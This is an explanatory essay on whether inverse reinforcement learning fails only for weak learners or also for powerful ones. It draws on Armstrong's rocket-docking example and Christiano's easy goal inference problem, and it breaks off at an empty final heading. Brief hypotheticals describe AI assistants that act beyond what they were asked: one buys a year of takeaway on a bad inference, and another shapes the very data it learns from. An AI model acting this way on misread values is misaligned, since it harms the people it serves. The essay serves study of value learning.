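# Whether inverse reinforcement learning fails only for weak AI systems or also for powerful ones

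## What inverse reinforcement learning is, and what "weak" and "powerful" mean

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what the person does. For example, a computer might record someone driving and infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is for that driver. Engineers adopted IRL for tasks that people find easier to demonstrate than to describe. Some researchers have since proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values, but it has well-known failures when used for that purpose. The dispute is about what causes them. One side blames limited data, limited computing power and crude models of people, in which case the failures should fade as AI improves. The other side holds that the failures would remain even with unlimited data and computing power, or that they do more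 harm as the system becomes more powerful.

The *learner* is the AI system that does the inferring, and the *demonstrator* is the person whose behaviour it observes. "Weak" and "powerful" always describe the learner.

### From reward to behaviour and back

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state, and transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible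 from then on.

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner infers a reward function from a record of behaviour, given the states, the actions and usually the transition probabilities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it a formal statement and its first algorithms. Economists had already been working on a closely related problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard economic model of repeated choice, which labour economists use to recover workers' preferences from the jobs they take, is the same probabilistic model as a popular form of IRL.

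### Three models of the person

A learner can't infer anything about reward from behaviour without assuming something about how the two are connected. This assumption is the human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete account of the connection would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. In practice, IRL algorithms use much simpler models, and three of them cover most of the literature.

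- **The optimal agent.** The demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q. This assumes no mistakes at all, so one slip is enough to rule out the demonstrator's true reward.
- **The Boltzmann-rational agent.** The demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability P(a|s) proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). This assumes that people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The number β sets how much less often: at β = 0 the choice is random, at β = 1 an action that is worse by one unit is about 2.7 times less likely, at β = 3 about 20 times, and as β grows the agent approaches the optimal one.
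- **The maximum causal entropy agent.** The demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions at each step. This assumes that people are as unpredictable as their pursuit of reward allows, given only what they know when they act.

The third model descends from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which looks for the most random distribution over whole paths that still matches the observed behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains why later work added the word "causal". The randomness of a whole path includes chance events in the environment, so an agent that maximises it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The causal version counts only the randomness of the agent's own choices.

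The second and third models look alike, but they can predict different behavior for the same person. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. A Boltzmann-rational driver splits evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% of the trips and the other two get 25% each. Under maximum entropy, each route gets a third. If the two routes that share a road are made worse by 0.1 units, with β = 1 and an entropy bonus of matching size, the Boltzmann driver takes the shared road a little under half the time. The maximum-entropy driver still takes it about 64% of the time, because it leads to two routes rather than one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, makes the general point that causal-entropy agents may take suboptimal actions with high probability.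 A learner that assumes the wrong one of these two models would infer a liking for the shared road in a driver who has none, or miss a driver's dislike of it.

The randomness can also be interpreted in different ways. Gleave and Toyer treat a suboptimal action as a random mistake. In the economists' version, the action is not a mistake, because the person had a momentary reason for it that the observer cannot see. Kang shows that the two accounts, suitably scaled, predict exactly the same data.

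### Why infer a reward instead of copying

One reason to learn a taxi driver's reward, rather than copy the driver's behavior, is that the reward can transfer to new situations. A learned reward for each kind of road and turn applies to any destination, whereas a copied trip from the airport to a hotel doesn't help with a trip to the hospital. Ziebart and colleagues learned such rewards from 12 weeks of location records from 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 held-out trips, their predicted routes overlapped with 78.8% of the distance actually driven, against 72.4% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route.

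The other reason is to do better than the demonstrator. A learner can do this only if its model of the human correctly separates the driver's mistakes from what the driver wants. It can then plan for what the driver wants and leave out the mistakes, whereas a system that copies the driver reproduces both.

Much of IRL's early success didn't depend on recovering the expert's reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars, with unknown weights. The expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals, so a policy that matches the expert's expected feature totals earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gets close to the expert's performance, though they acknowledge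 that it may not recover the expert's reward function.

Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of IRL. When the goal is imitation, a wrong reward does no damage as long as it yields good imitation, but someone who uses IRL to find out what a person actually wants needs the right reward. Russell's proposal for AI safety uses IRL for the second purpose. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues argue that a system must align its values with people's to help them without posing unwarranted risks. They model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is.

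### Many rewards, one behaviour

Even with a perfect human model and a complete record of what the demonstrator does in every state, the reward may be unidentifiable, meaning that the data do not settle it however much of it there is. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and reward depends only on the state. Write R for the list of rewards, P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy and P_a for the matrix under action a. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

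(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the observed policy, so the condition means that no other action leads, on average, to better states than the observed one. Every reward that satisfies these inequalities explains the behaviour equally well, and R = 0 always satisfies them. A person who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently, so no observation can rule out that the learner is observing such a person.

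The set also contains more plausible rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the units. Under the Boltzmann model, doubling the rewards while halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if the process runs for a fixed time or forever, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that it is not harmless when the length of the episode depends on the choices. For example, a commuter who gets a bonus for every minute on the road may never go home.

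Potential shaping also changes the reward without changing which policy is optimal. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole path, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no choice can alter, so all policies keep their ranking. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for maximum-entropy demonstrators in a fixed environment, this is the only ambiguity apart from rewards in places the demonstrator never reaches.

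Gleave and Toyer say that a learner may ignore differences in scale and shaping, since these never change the optimal policy. This holds as long as the reward depends on the outcome of a step. A reward that depends on the action can fail when the environment changes. For example, suppose a robot watches a cook open the left drawer, take out a knife and chop. A reward for having the knife and a shaped version that rewards opening the left drawer both fit everything the cook does, as long as the knives stay in that drawer. If the knives are moved to the right-hand drawer, a robot with the second reward still opens the left one.

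The same example suggests the remedy, which is to watch the cook in more than one kitchen. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) analyzes this approach for optimal agents whose rewards depend on states. It separates ambiguity that no experiment can remove (units, constants, the all-zero reward) from ambiguity that remains only because the learner has seen too few environments. In the paper's illustration, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little less. Its behavior in a maze with different walls shows that it does value y. In another maze, its behavior shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives some information about how much it values one relative to the other.

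If the learner can set the transition probabilities freely, it needs very few experiments. It first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at once, to find the best and worst states by knockout. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. Estimates from a single environment are less accurate. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1, Amin and Singh's best single-maze estimate was still off by more than 5 on its worst square.

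They admit that nobody can rearrange a person's world at will. The choice of environments matters too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. What a learner picks up in the first carries over to the second, but even unlimited feedback in the second can leave it with a reward that fails in the first. Assistance games have the same problem, because the original version has only one environment, as Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) note in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. All these results assume a known model of the human. A learner that does not know how rational the demonstrator is faces a further, worse ambiguity.

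### Three things that "power" can mean

People who say that a more powerful AI would do IRL better, or worse, may mean different things by "powerful". *Inference power* is the computing power and data the system has for working out what the demonstrator wants. *Planning power* is how well the system finds actions that score highly on its learned reward. *Influence* is the system's ability to change the behaviour or preferences it is learning from.

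An assistant that helps a family with its food can be powerful in one way and weak in others. Suppose it has two years of receipts, a camera over the dinner table and a data centre to fit its models, but only suggests one item for a shopping list that the family mostly ignores. It has great inference power but little power to plan or to influence what the family does. A second assistant has three days of data, from a week when both parents worked late, but it also has a superb planner and access to the family's bank account. It concludes that they love takeaway and buys a year of it at a very good price. Its inference is poor, and its planning makes the mistake expensive. A third assistant is a crude rule that reorders whatever the family finished last week. It barely infers and does not plan, but it fills the fridge, the family eats what is there, and those meals become the next week's data.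 After some months, the data may reflect the rule as much as the family's tastes.

The three powers interact. Most IRL algorithms contain a planner, because they test a candidate reward by computing how a person with that reward would act. Influence can also help inference. In Amin and Singh's setting, the experimenter learns quickly because it can redesign the mazes and so control what the agent can do. A household assistant that moved the knives to see how the cook responded would be learning in the same way.

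The question is whether the error in the learned reward goes away as inference power grows without limit. A *weak-learner argument* is that IRL fails because inference power is limited, so more of it would help. A *limit argument* is that IRL fails even with unlimited computing power and data, either because the reward is unidentifiable or because of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the human model and how people really behave. How much of the reward can be identified depends on what the unlimited data includes. Footage of many different kitchens removes much of the classic ambiguity, which endless footage of one kitchen would leave unchanged.

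If planning power or influence grows instead of inference power, any remaining error could do more harm. This could be true even if greater inference power would eventually have removed the error, so a person can accept a weak-learner argument about where the mistakes come from and still expect a more capable system to do more damage with them.

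## The case that the method fails only while the learner is weak

If IRL fails because the learner has too little data and computing power, one remedy is to give it less to work out. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, suggested a way to do this in a series of blog posts titled *Goal completion*. People can usually state part of what they want, so the designers give the AI that part and records of people doing the task, and the AI infers only the rest of the reward function. Armstrong defended the idea as a help for weaker systems, and the weak-learner argument is unusually clear in his exchange with a commenter about it.

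### A rocket with half a goal

Armstrong's example is a rocket that must dock at a space station. In the *Goal completion* post on algorithms, space is a circle of 100 squares. Each turn, the rocket moves by its current velocity, and then its velocity changes by the chosen acceleration, which can be any whole number from −3 to 3. The rocket starts at rest at square 36 and docks by reaching the station at square 0 with zero velocity. There is a penalty of 1 for each turn before docking. An acceleration of 2 in either direction adds another 10 because some passengers find it uncomfortable, and an acceleration of 3 adds another 1,000 because it kills some of them.

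The designers tell the AI only that it should dock and that each turn carries a penalty of 1, and they show it an expert's flight. The expert accelerates by +1 (toward the station) for six turns, which covers 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 squares, and then by −1 for six turns, which covers 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21. The rocket docks after 12 turns.

An AI that followed only the stated goal would fly faster. With accelerations of up to 2, it can dock in nine turns: two at +2, one without acceleration, two more at +2 and four at −2. These four stages cover 2, 4, 10 and 20 squares respectively. If it also uses accelerations of 3, it can dock in seven turns: three at +3, one without acceleration and three at −3.

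| Plan | Accelerations of 2 | Accelerations of 3 | Cost by the stated goal | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's flight, 12 turns | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Nine turns | 8 | 0 | 9 | 89 |
| Seven turns | 0 | 6 | 7 | 6,007 |

An expert who cared only about arriving soon would not take 12 turns, so something about the faster plans must be bad. The stated goal is supposed to help by letting the learner predict what the expert would do if that goal left nothing out. The learner then needs to explain only the departures from that prediction.

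An earlier version of the rocket shows why this is useful. It carries one passenger and has a pair of dice hanging in the windshield, which fly off if the rocket overshoots the station. In every expert flight the passenger stays alive and the dice stay attached, so the flights alone can't be used to tell which of the two matters. But overshooting wastes time, so the stated goal already predicts that the dice will stay attached, and this is no evidence that anybody cares about them. The stated goal does not predict gentle acceleration. A commenter on the first *Goal completion* post about the rocket made a similar point using linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under constraints, in which a constraint has a nonzero shadow price only if it changes the best plan.

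The hint works only if the designers can also promise that it is roughly right. Another commenter pointed out that the AI could not otherwise rule out an extra +2 per turn in the true reward. That would turn the penalty for delay into a bonus and make the stated goal useless.

### What happens when a feature is missing

Armstrong builds on Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm. The rocket has four features. φ₀ is 1 when the rocket is docked, φ₁ is always 1, φ₂ is 1 for an acceleration of 2 in either direction, and φ₃ is 1 for an acceleration of 3. Otherwise they are 0. The reward for action a in state s is

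R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a),

and the true weights w are 1, −1, −10 and −1,000, all divided by 1,012 so that their sizes add up to 1. A docked rocket gets 1 − 1 = 0 per turn, so its costs stop.

For any policy π, the learner can add up how much of each feature the policy collects over time:

μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t, a_t)].

The policy's expected reward is then w·μ(π). The expert's flight has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ) for φ₁, because every turn counts, and γ¹²/(1−γ) for φ₀, because the rocket is docked from turn 12 onwards. Its totals for φ₂ and φ₃ are zero.

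The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it looks for weights under which the expert outscores every policy on the list, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when some random mixture of the listed policies collects almost the same feature totals as the expert. In goal completion, the designers fix the weights they know and the algorithm searches over the others. If the learner has all four features, Armstrong expects the algorithm to work as usual and produce a policy that flies gently.

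He then removes accelerations of 3 from the example and hides φ₂ from the learner. The learner now has two features and already knows both weights, so it has none left to adjust. Its best policy under those weights docks in nine turns and collects γ⁹/(1−γ) of φ₀, more than the expert does. If the designers loosen the stated goal so that the learner can also consider the opposite weights, the best policy under those never docks and collects no φ₀, because every turn outside the station earns a reward.

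Now the algorithm can match the expert by flipping a weighted coin before launch. With probability γ³ the rocket flies the nine-turn plan, and otherwise it never docks. Its expected total of φ₀ is γ³ × γ⁹/(1−γ) = γ¹²/(1−γ), which equals the expert's total. If γ is 0.95, about 86% of flights reach the station quickly and uncomfortably, and 14% never reach it. This meets the algorithm's test for a perfect match, even though the expert docks gently every time. Matching the expert's feature totals guarantees the expert's reward only if the features include everything the expert cares about.

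Showing the learner more flights doesn't fix this. Armstrong imagines a cosmic wind that gives the rocket a random position and velocity on its first turn, so the learner sees the expert fly from many starting points. The learner still finds a mixture of fast docking and no docking that matches the expert's average, because none of its features distinguishes a gentle flight from a rough one.

### Guessing the missing feature

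The learner therefore has to guess what is missing. It could be sure of including it by adding a separate feature for each combination of state and action. In the smaller rocket world, with 10,000 states and five actions, that makes 50,000 features. A reward with so many adjustable weights can fit anything. For example, it could give a bonus for each of the expert's 12 moves and a penalty for everything else, which would reproduce the flight from square 36 but give no guidance for a flight from square 50.

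The learner needs a short list of plausible candidate features, which Armstrong says could come from a prior over likely features or from a neural network that has processed the data. The learner ranks the candidates by how well they explain the difference between the expert's moves and its own mixture. The ranking can't replace the short list, because a feature that records every difference would always rank first.

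In the rocket world, actions have the same meaning in every state, so features that depend only on the action are natural guesses. The right feature is "accelerates by 2 in either direction", but a learner might well try "accelerates by +2" first. If it penalises only that, the best plan speeds up gently, brakes hard and docks in 11 turns. The expert takes 12, so the learner adds "accelerates by −2" and arrives at the correct behaviour one round later.

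Limited inference power causes the problem here because it forces the learner to work from a short list of features. A learner with unlimited computing power could give every possible feature some prior weight and test them all against every flight it had. With enough varied flights, the features that fit only by accident would drop out. A weak learner has to discard nearly all the candidates before testing them, and if it discards the right one, spending more time on the rest won't recover it.

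### "Lesser agents"

A commenter on the first rocket post doubted that any of this was new. IRL algorithms already existed for small problems, and others could handle larger ones by approximating. In the commenter's view, goal completion added only a wrong preliminary reward function that might serve as a hint. The commenter thought it more natural to treat what people say as further evidence about their goals. The AI could learn how statements relate to goals, or model the user as someone who chooses words to be understood by the AI.

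Armstrong agreed that this would be the right approach "at extreme computing power", provided someone had found the right way to ground evidence about goals. For "lesser agents", he wanted to see whether there was anything to learn from his own approach.

The commenter replied that existing IRL algorithms solve the problem in principle, and that the hint adds little information the learner couldn't get from behaviour. Armstrong therefore seemed to be worried that IRL won't work while AI is weak, rather than when it becomes powerful. That is an empirical claim about particular algorithms. To support it, Armstrong would have to show that some modification to the algorithms he expected to fail made them perform better in practice.

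The demand is fair, and the rocket posts don't meet it. They work through the example by hand and report no runs of any algorithm, with or without a stated goal. They show how a learner with a missing feature goes wrong, but not how often real learners lack a feature they need, or whether giving them a partial goal helps more than putting the same effort into extra demonstrations.

Armstrong's concession is also conditional. He grants that IRL works at extreme computing power if the learner connects evidence to goals correctly, and the human model is what connects them. Whether unlimited computing power and data would produce such a model is a separate question, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem. The commenter's claim that IRL solves the rocket problem in principle also assumes a human model. That assumption is harmless in the rocket world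 because the expert flies perfectly.

### Where the computing power goes

The weak-learner argument doesn't depend on goal completion. It can start from what any algorithm of this kind has to do.

Planning takes the most computation, because the algorithm has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. The full rocket world has 10,000 states and seven actions, or 70,000 combinations. Value iteration, a standard method, sweeps through all of them repeatedly, and with γ = 0.99 it takes about 460 sweeps to shrink the error a hundredfold. That is about 32 million small calculations per candidate reward, which a laptop can do easily. But adding a second rocket that has to avoid the first raises the number of states to 100 million and the number of combinations to 4.9 billion. Each further rocket multiplies the work by another 70,000. Kitchens and cities contain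 many more things to keep track of than two rockets, so practical algorithms have to approximate, and a poor approximation can make a correct reward look as if it doesn't fit the behaviour.

Data are also scarce. The expert's flight passes through 13 of the 10,000 states, counting the docked one, and doesn't show what the expert would do in the other 9,987. When flights vary by chance, the learner has to estimate the expert's feature totals by averaging over flights. The error of that average falls only with the square root of the number of flights, so halving it takes four times as many.

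People have traditionally written the features by hand, and a reward built from those features can't express anything people forgot to include. In the coin-flipping rocket example, the algorithm finishes and reports a match despite such an omission.

All of these problems shrink as inference power grows. Faster computers plan better, longer records cover more states, and a learner that builds its own features depends less on a programmer's foresight. A more capable learner can also get better evidence. Armstrong suggests that a moderately advanced system could ask people whether a candidate feature is a good one, and that a more advanced system could look for the information. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because a powerful learner isn't limited to the recordings it was given.

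### What the expert's flights can't reveal

The rocket example also contains a failure that more computing power does not fix. Suppose we restore accelerations of 3 and give the learner all four features and a perfect planner. The learner has the correct penalty for a turn and must infer the penalties for accelerations of 2 and 3.

Ignoring discounting, the expert's flight puts a lower limit on the penalties for accelerations of 2 and 3. With three accelerations of 2, the rocket could have docked in ten turns (+2, +2, +1, 0, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, −2), saving two. The expert chose not to, so the penalty for an acceleration of 2 must be at least two-thirds of the penalty for a turn. With two accelerations of 3, the rocket could have docked in nine turns (+3, +1, +1, +1, 0, −1, −1, −1, −3), saving three. By the same reasoning, the penalty for an acceleration of 3 must be at least one and a half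 times the penalty for a turn.

Any penalties of 1.5 or more for discomfort and death explain the flight perfectly. The true penalties are 10 for discomfort and 1,000 for death, but 2 for each fits equally well. So does 1,000 for discomfort and 10 for death, which treats discomfort as a hundred times worse than death.

Any number of recordings of the same flight would give the same two limits. Flights from other squares could raise the limits, but the expert avoids both accelerations wherever the flight begins, so the learner would never find out which one the expert would choose if forced. Armstrong says the learner should end up flying correctly with accelerations of 0 and 1 but won't know the trade-off between 2 and 3. A learner with the two penalties reversed would fly just like the expert until someone was in a hurry, and would then choose the fatal acceleration over the uncomfortable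 one.

One commenter imagined an AI that reports this kind of uncertainty to its designers. It would tell them that there seems to be an unstated penalty of at least a certain size for accelerating by more than 1, and ask whether the penalty is real or the experts just lacked imagination. That would be sensible, but the designers would have to supply the answer.

Armstrong's remedy is to have the learner observe a flight in which the rocket carries urgently needed medicine, so the penalty for each turn of delay is 30 instead of 1. The best plan takes nine turns and uses five accelerations of 2 (+2, +2, +2, +1, −1, −1, −1, −2, −2). The expert chose this plan even though two accelerations of 3 would have gotten the rocket there just as soon. From this one flight, the learner can conclude that an acceleration of 3 is at least two and a half times as bad as an acceleration of 2. Armstrong also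 suggests asking actuaries, who may already have worked out how people trade off injury against death.

A defender of the weak-learner argument could say that a powerful system would find the medicine flight or the actuaries by itself, and it might, but only if that evidence exists. If no pilot has ever been in that much of a hurry and no one has put a price on the risk, the system would have to ask. The same kind of ambiguity arises with the cook whose knives are always in the left-hand drawer, but here the two possibilities are a sore neck and a death.

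Even the reward that Armstrong calls the true one favors the wrong behavior outside the range of distances he chose. In the first version of the rocket, the passenger's death subtracts 1,000 from the reward once, and the station is always less than 250,000 squares away. No trip takes much more than 1,000 turns, so killing the passenger to save time never increases the total reward. Armstrong notes that on a long enough trip it does. The break-even distance is about 1.4 million squares, where accelerating by 3 all the way saves roughly 1,000 turns. A learner that recovered this reward exactly, from any number of shorter flights, would have the same flaw.

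### Slips, biases and prejudices

So far the expert has flown perfectly, but real pilots don't. The *Goal completion* post on noise and bias tries to work out which of their odd moves express a preference. In Armstrong's terminology, *noise* means that the pilot chose the right action but the rocket did something else. An *error* is a wrong choice of action, and a *bias* is a wrong plan. A *prejudice* is a preference the pilot would disown if someone pointed it out.

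He starts with a noisy rocket, which 5% of the time accelerates by one unit less than the pilot asked. Suppose the pilot needs to slow down by two units, and the rocket slows by one unit twice when braking by two once would have been enough. The pilot may dislike hard braking, or the rocket may have fallen short when the pilot tried to brake by two. The second explanation needs one preference fewer, so a learner that favours simple explanations may choose it and miss a real dislike. But each flight like this makes the dislike about 20 times more likely relative to the noise, and three flights make it thousands of times more likely. The weak-learner argument is right here, at least while the learner knows how noisy the rocket is.

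Errors and biases take more work to identify. Suppose that, without noise, the pilot should accelerate for three more turns and then brake. With noise, braking may fall short, so the pilot should start braking now, but accelerates instead. Armstrong offers three explanations: the pilot doesn't want to dock, has made an error, or is overconfident and has planned as if the rocket were perfectly reliable. The pilot's next moves help to distinguish these. A pilot who has made an error will try to undo it on the next turn. An overconfident pilot will carry on with the plan and, when it fails, shuffle back and forth at the station. When the plan happens to succeed, the same pilot docks without shuffling, which shows that the shuffling doesn't come from a taste for odd manoeuvres.

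A commenter added a fourth explanation, that the pilot doesn't mind hard braking very much. If braking by 2 carries a penalty of 10 and any other move carries a penalty of 1, gambling to save a turn is reasonable as long as the chance of needing to brake hard is below about 11%. This pilot knows and accepts the odds, but on many flights will behave just like an overconfident one. To tell the two apart, the learner would have to see flights with different odds and check whether the pilot stops gambling when the risk is too high. Armstrong had no answer for overconfident pilots who have developed habits to compensate, such as approaching very cautiously and then manoeuvring recklessly at the end.

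For prejudices, he has the AI make offers and vary its descriptions instead of relying on observation. His example is a pilot who unconsciously presses harder on the accelerator when the "Ride of the Valkyries" is playing. Before the flight, the AI offers to tell the pilot what music will be on, perhaps for a small price. A pilot who really prefers to fly fast to Wagner will accept, since they need the information to plan. A pilot with an unconscious habit will see no point in it. The AI can also describe the same acceleration as "+2" or as "the highest safe acceleration". If the pilot reacts differently to the two descriptions, what looks like a preference may partly be a false fear that the rocket will break apart.

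These are clever tests, but they need a learner that can intervene and someone who has already decided what the results mean. Armstrong's definition of prejudice assumes that a preference doesn't count if its owner would disown it. That is a normative assumption, and it could not have been learned from any record of flights. Someone else might hold that a pilot who enjoys flying fast to Wagner has that preference, even without ever having thought about it.

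In the comments on the rocket post, one commenter imagined pilots who spend ten turns on a paper checklist before they launch, and asked whether the AI would also sit still for ten turns, out of a superstition it had learned from them. Armstrong replied that improving on people was the next step, once the AI could imitate them properly, and that this meant telling noise from performance. Another commenter called that a very big problem. Armstrong agreed, but thought that an AI that mistook some biases for values would waste a lot of effort and might not be as terrible as it could be, though he admitted that this needed more analysis. At the time, he hoped an algorithm could separate preferences from everything that merely resembles them. He and Mindermann later argued the opposite in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which holds that observing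 the behavior of an agent whose degree of rationality is unknown cannot settle what it wants.

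## The case that unlimited data and computing power do not solve it

To test whether IRL fails only because learners are weak, we can imagine a learner without those weaknesses, as Christiano does in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He gives the learner unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must then find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this problem easy because a real learner has much less to go on, but he thinks it is wide open, and still very tough when the person lives in a toy universe and makes only simple decisions.

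The table would fill every gap in the rocket learner's data. It covers all 10,000 states, the flight with the urgent medicine, and flights that nobody will ever make. Because speech is also behavior, the learner can look up how the pilot would answer any question, and how the answer would change after an hour of argument or a year of training. If a learner with this table still can't work out what the pilot wants, the reason isn't a lack of data or computing power.

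### Why perfect prediction is not enough

A learner with the table can predict the person perfectly, so it can also act exactly as the person would, which is enough for some tasks. But part of the promise of AI is that it will make better decisions than the best available expert, and Christiano thinks this is also where AI is hardest to control. An AI can do better than the person only by choosing differently from the table in some situations, and predicting the person more accurately doesn't show it which ones.

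The learner needs a model of the person's mistakes to tell which behaviour shows what the person wants and which to ignore. In most IRL work, this error model is a technical detail that lets the algorithm tolerate imperfect data. Christiano calls it "the main affair", because any improvement on the person's performance has to come from it.

Choosing the model that predicts best, the usual method, doesn't work here. Suppose the table records that a woman on a diet says at lunch that she doesn't want cake that evening, eats two slices when the cake is in front of her, and says the next morning that she regrets it. On one account, she wants to keep to the diet but gives in when cake is close. On another, she wants the cake, and has learned to say the other things among people who diet. Both accounts predict all three entries, but an assistant that believed the first would keep cake out of the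 house, while one that believed the second would order more.

The learner can look up what she would say if asked which account is right. The first account treats her answer as sincere, and the second treats it as more of the same polite talk. Most people would give her considered answer more weight than what she does at the table. That is a reasonable normative assumption, but the learner can't infer it from data on her behavior, because her answer is just more behavior. A learner could also reject the second account as too contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof addresses whether a preference for simple explanations could settle such cases.

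Christiano therefore doubts that ordinary machine learning can produce the error model. Training improves a model by reducing its prediction errors, and both accounts of the dieter already predict the dieter's behavior without error.

Writing the error model by hand seems no easier to him. The models he had seen either added random noise to the observations or assumed that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. He thinks real decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is probably reproductive success, but few people want an assistant that maximises their number of descendants. He expects a full description of how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals to be about as hard to write as a full model of human behaviour.

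The standard human models have changed little since. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) still describes IRL methods as assuming an optimal policy plus decision noise. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2020) that he had looked for an alternative to this assumption because people are biased in many systematic ways, and it seemed hard to list them all by hand. He wondered whether deep learning could find the biases instead, an idea explored in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019).

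### Driving across town and designing a city

Christiano thinks IRL can infer people's goals in a narrow enough domain, where they behave almost rationally and a simple error model is about right. His example is driving from one place to another. Ziebart and colleagues' results fit this view, since they predicted the routes of Pittsburgh cab drivers well with a simple model. A cab driver makes similar trips every day and soon finds out which roads are slow, and a bad choice of road adds a few minutes to the trip.

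Christiano doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. These decisions have consequences far outside any simple domain. Planners also don't design enough cities to learn by repetition, so there is less reason to treat their usual choices as good ones. Someone may still find a way to build a general solution out of IRL in narrow domains. Christiano allows that it might not be very complicated, but he thinks it would take new ideas.

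He also likes the overall plan, in which an AI watches what people do and say, infers their preferences and then helps. Researchers can start on it now, and they can check in each domain whether AI systems are as good at inferring goals as they are at acting. He worries about what he calls the residual, which is what people need to know to control AI beyond what they need to know to build it. He expects ordinary progress to produce systems that predict people fairly well and match experts, but he isn't sure it would make the easy goal inference problem any easier. Cognitive scientists might solve that problem one day, but he thinks they are more likely to conclude that it wasn't well defined.

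### A slot for the utility function

Jacob Cannell thought the unlimited case was fairly easy. He and Christiano argued about it in the comments on Kaj_Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015), a post about whether AI systems could learn the same concepts as people. Cannell proposed fitting one large model to a record of human behaviour, with a utility function (their term for the reward function) as one of its components. The designers would then move the utility function into a more powerful agent, which would know more about the world and plan further ahead.

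With unlimited computing power, the learner could use Solomonoff induction, which considers every possible computer program and favours short ones that predict the data well. Cannell estimated that it would take one or two lines of code to ask for a prediction of a person's decisions, and perhaps a few hundred to ask for a separate utility function as well. He thought the real obstacles were limited inference power and limited data. The hardest data to get would concern situations that nobody has been in yet, and designers can't test a system in them either.

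Some everyday evidence supported his view, since people judge each other's preferences fairly well using approximations that take little computation. But they start with shared assumptions about what counts as a slip, a joke or a bad habit. Their success shows that workable assumptions exist for familiar situations, but not that a learner could find those assumptions in the data.

Christiano doubted that any separate part of the brain holds a utility function. If none does, a model of a person as a rational agent plus noise has to explain everything else about the person as noise. For example, to predict which considerations people won't have time for, the noise model would have to describe how they think, and Christiano suspected that this would make it as complex as the brain. The fitted utility function might then be a useful rule for predicting some small part of what people do, rather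 than a description of what they value.

Cannell replied that he was assuming very little, because a few lines of mathematics can describe every reinforcement learning agent, and with nearly unlimited perfect data those lines would not affect the result. Christiano agreed that they wouldn't and said this was his point. He argued that the designers can label one slot in the model "utility function", but the search selects for good prediction, and a model can predict well no matter what that slot contains.

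In a hypothetical example, a person makes a long series of yes-or-no choices and gets one in ten wrong, in a complicated but regular pattern. A simple model that treats the errors as random needs about 0.47 bits per choice, on average, to record what the person did. A complete model of the person's thinking needs no bits per choice, because it predicts each one exactly, but the model itself takes a billion bits to write down. A learner that minimizes the total number of bits will choose the simple model for roughly the first two billion choices and the complete model after that. The complete model may or may not represent the person's values as the reward. With less data, the learner would have kept the simple model, in which the reward at least has a definite role.

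### Two ways to fill the slot wrongly

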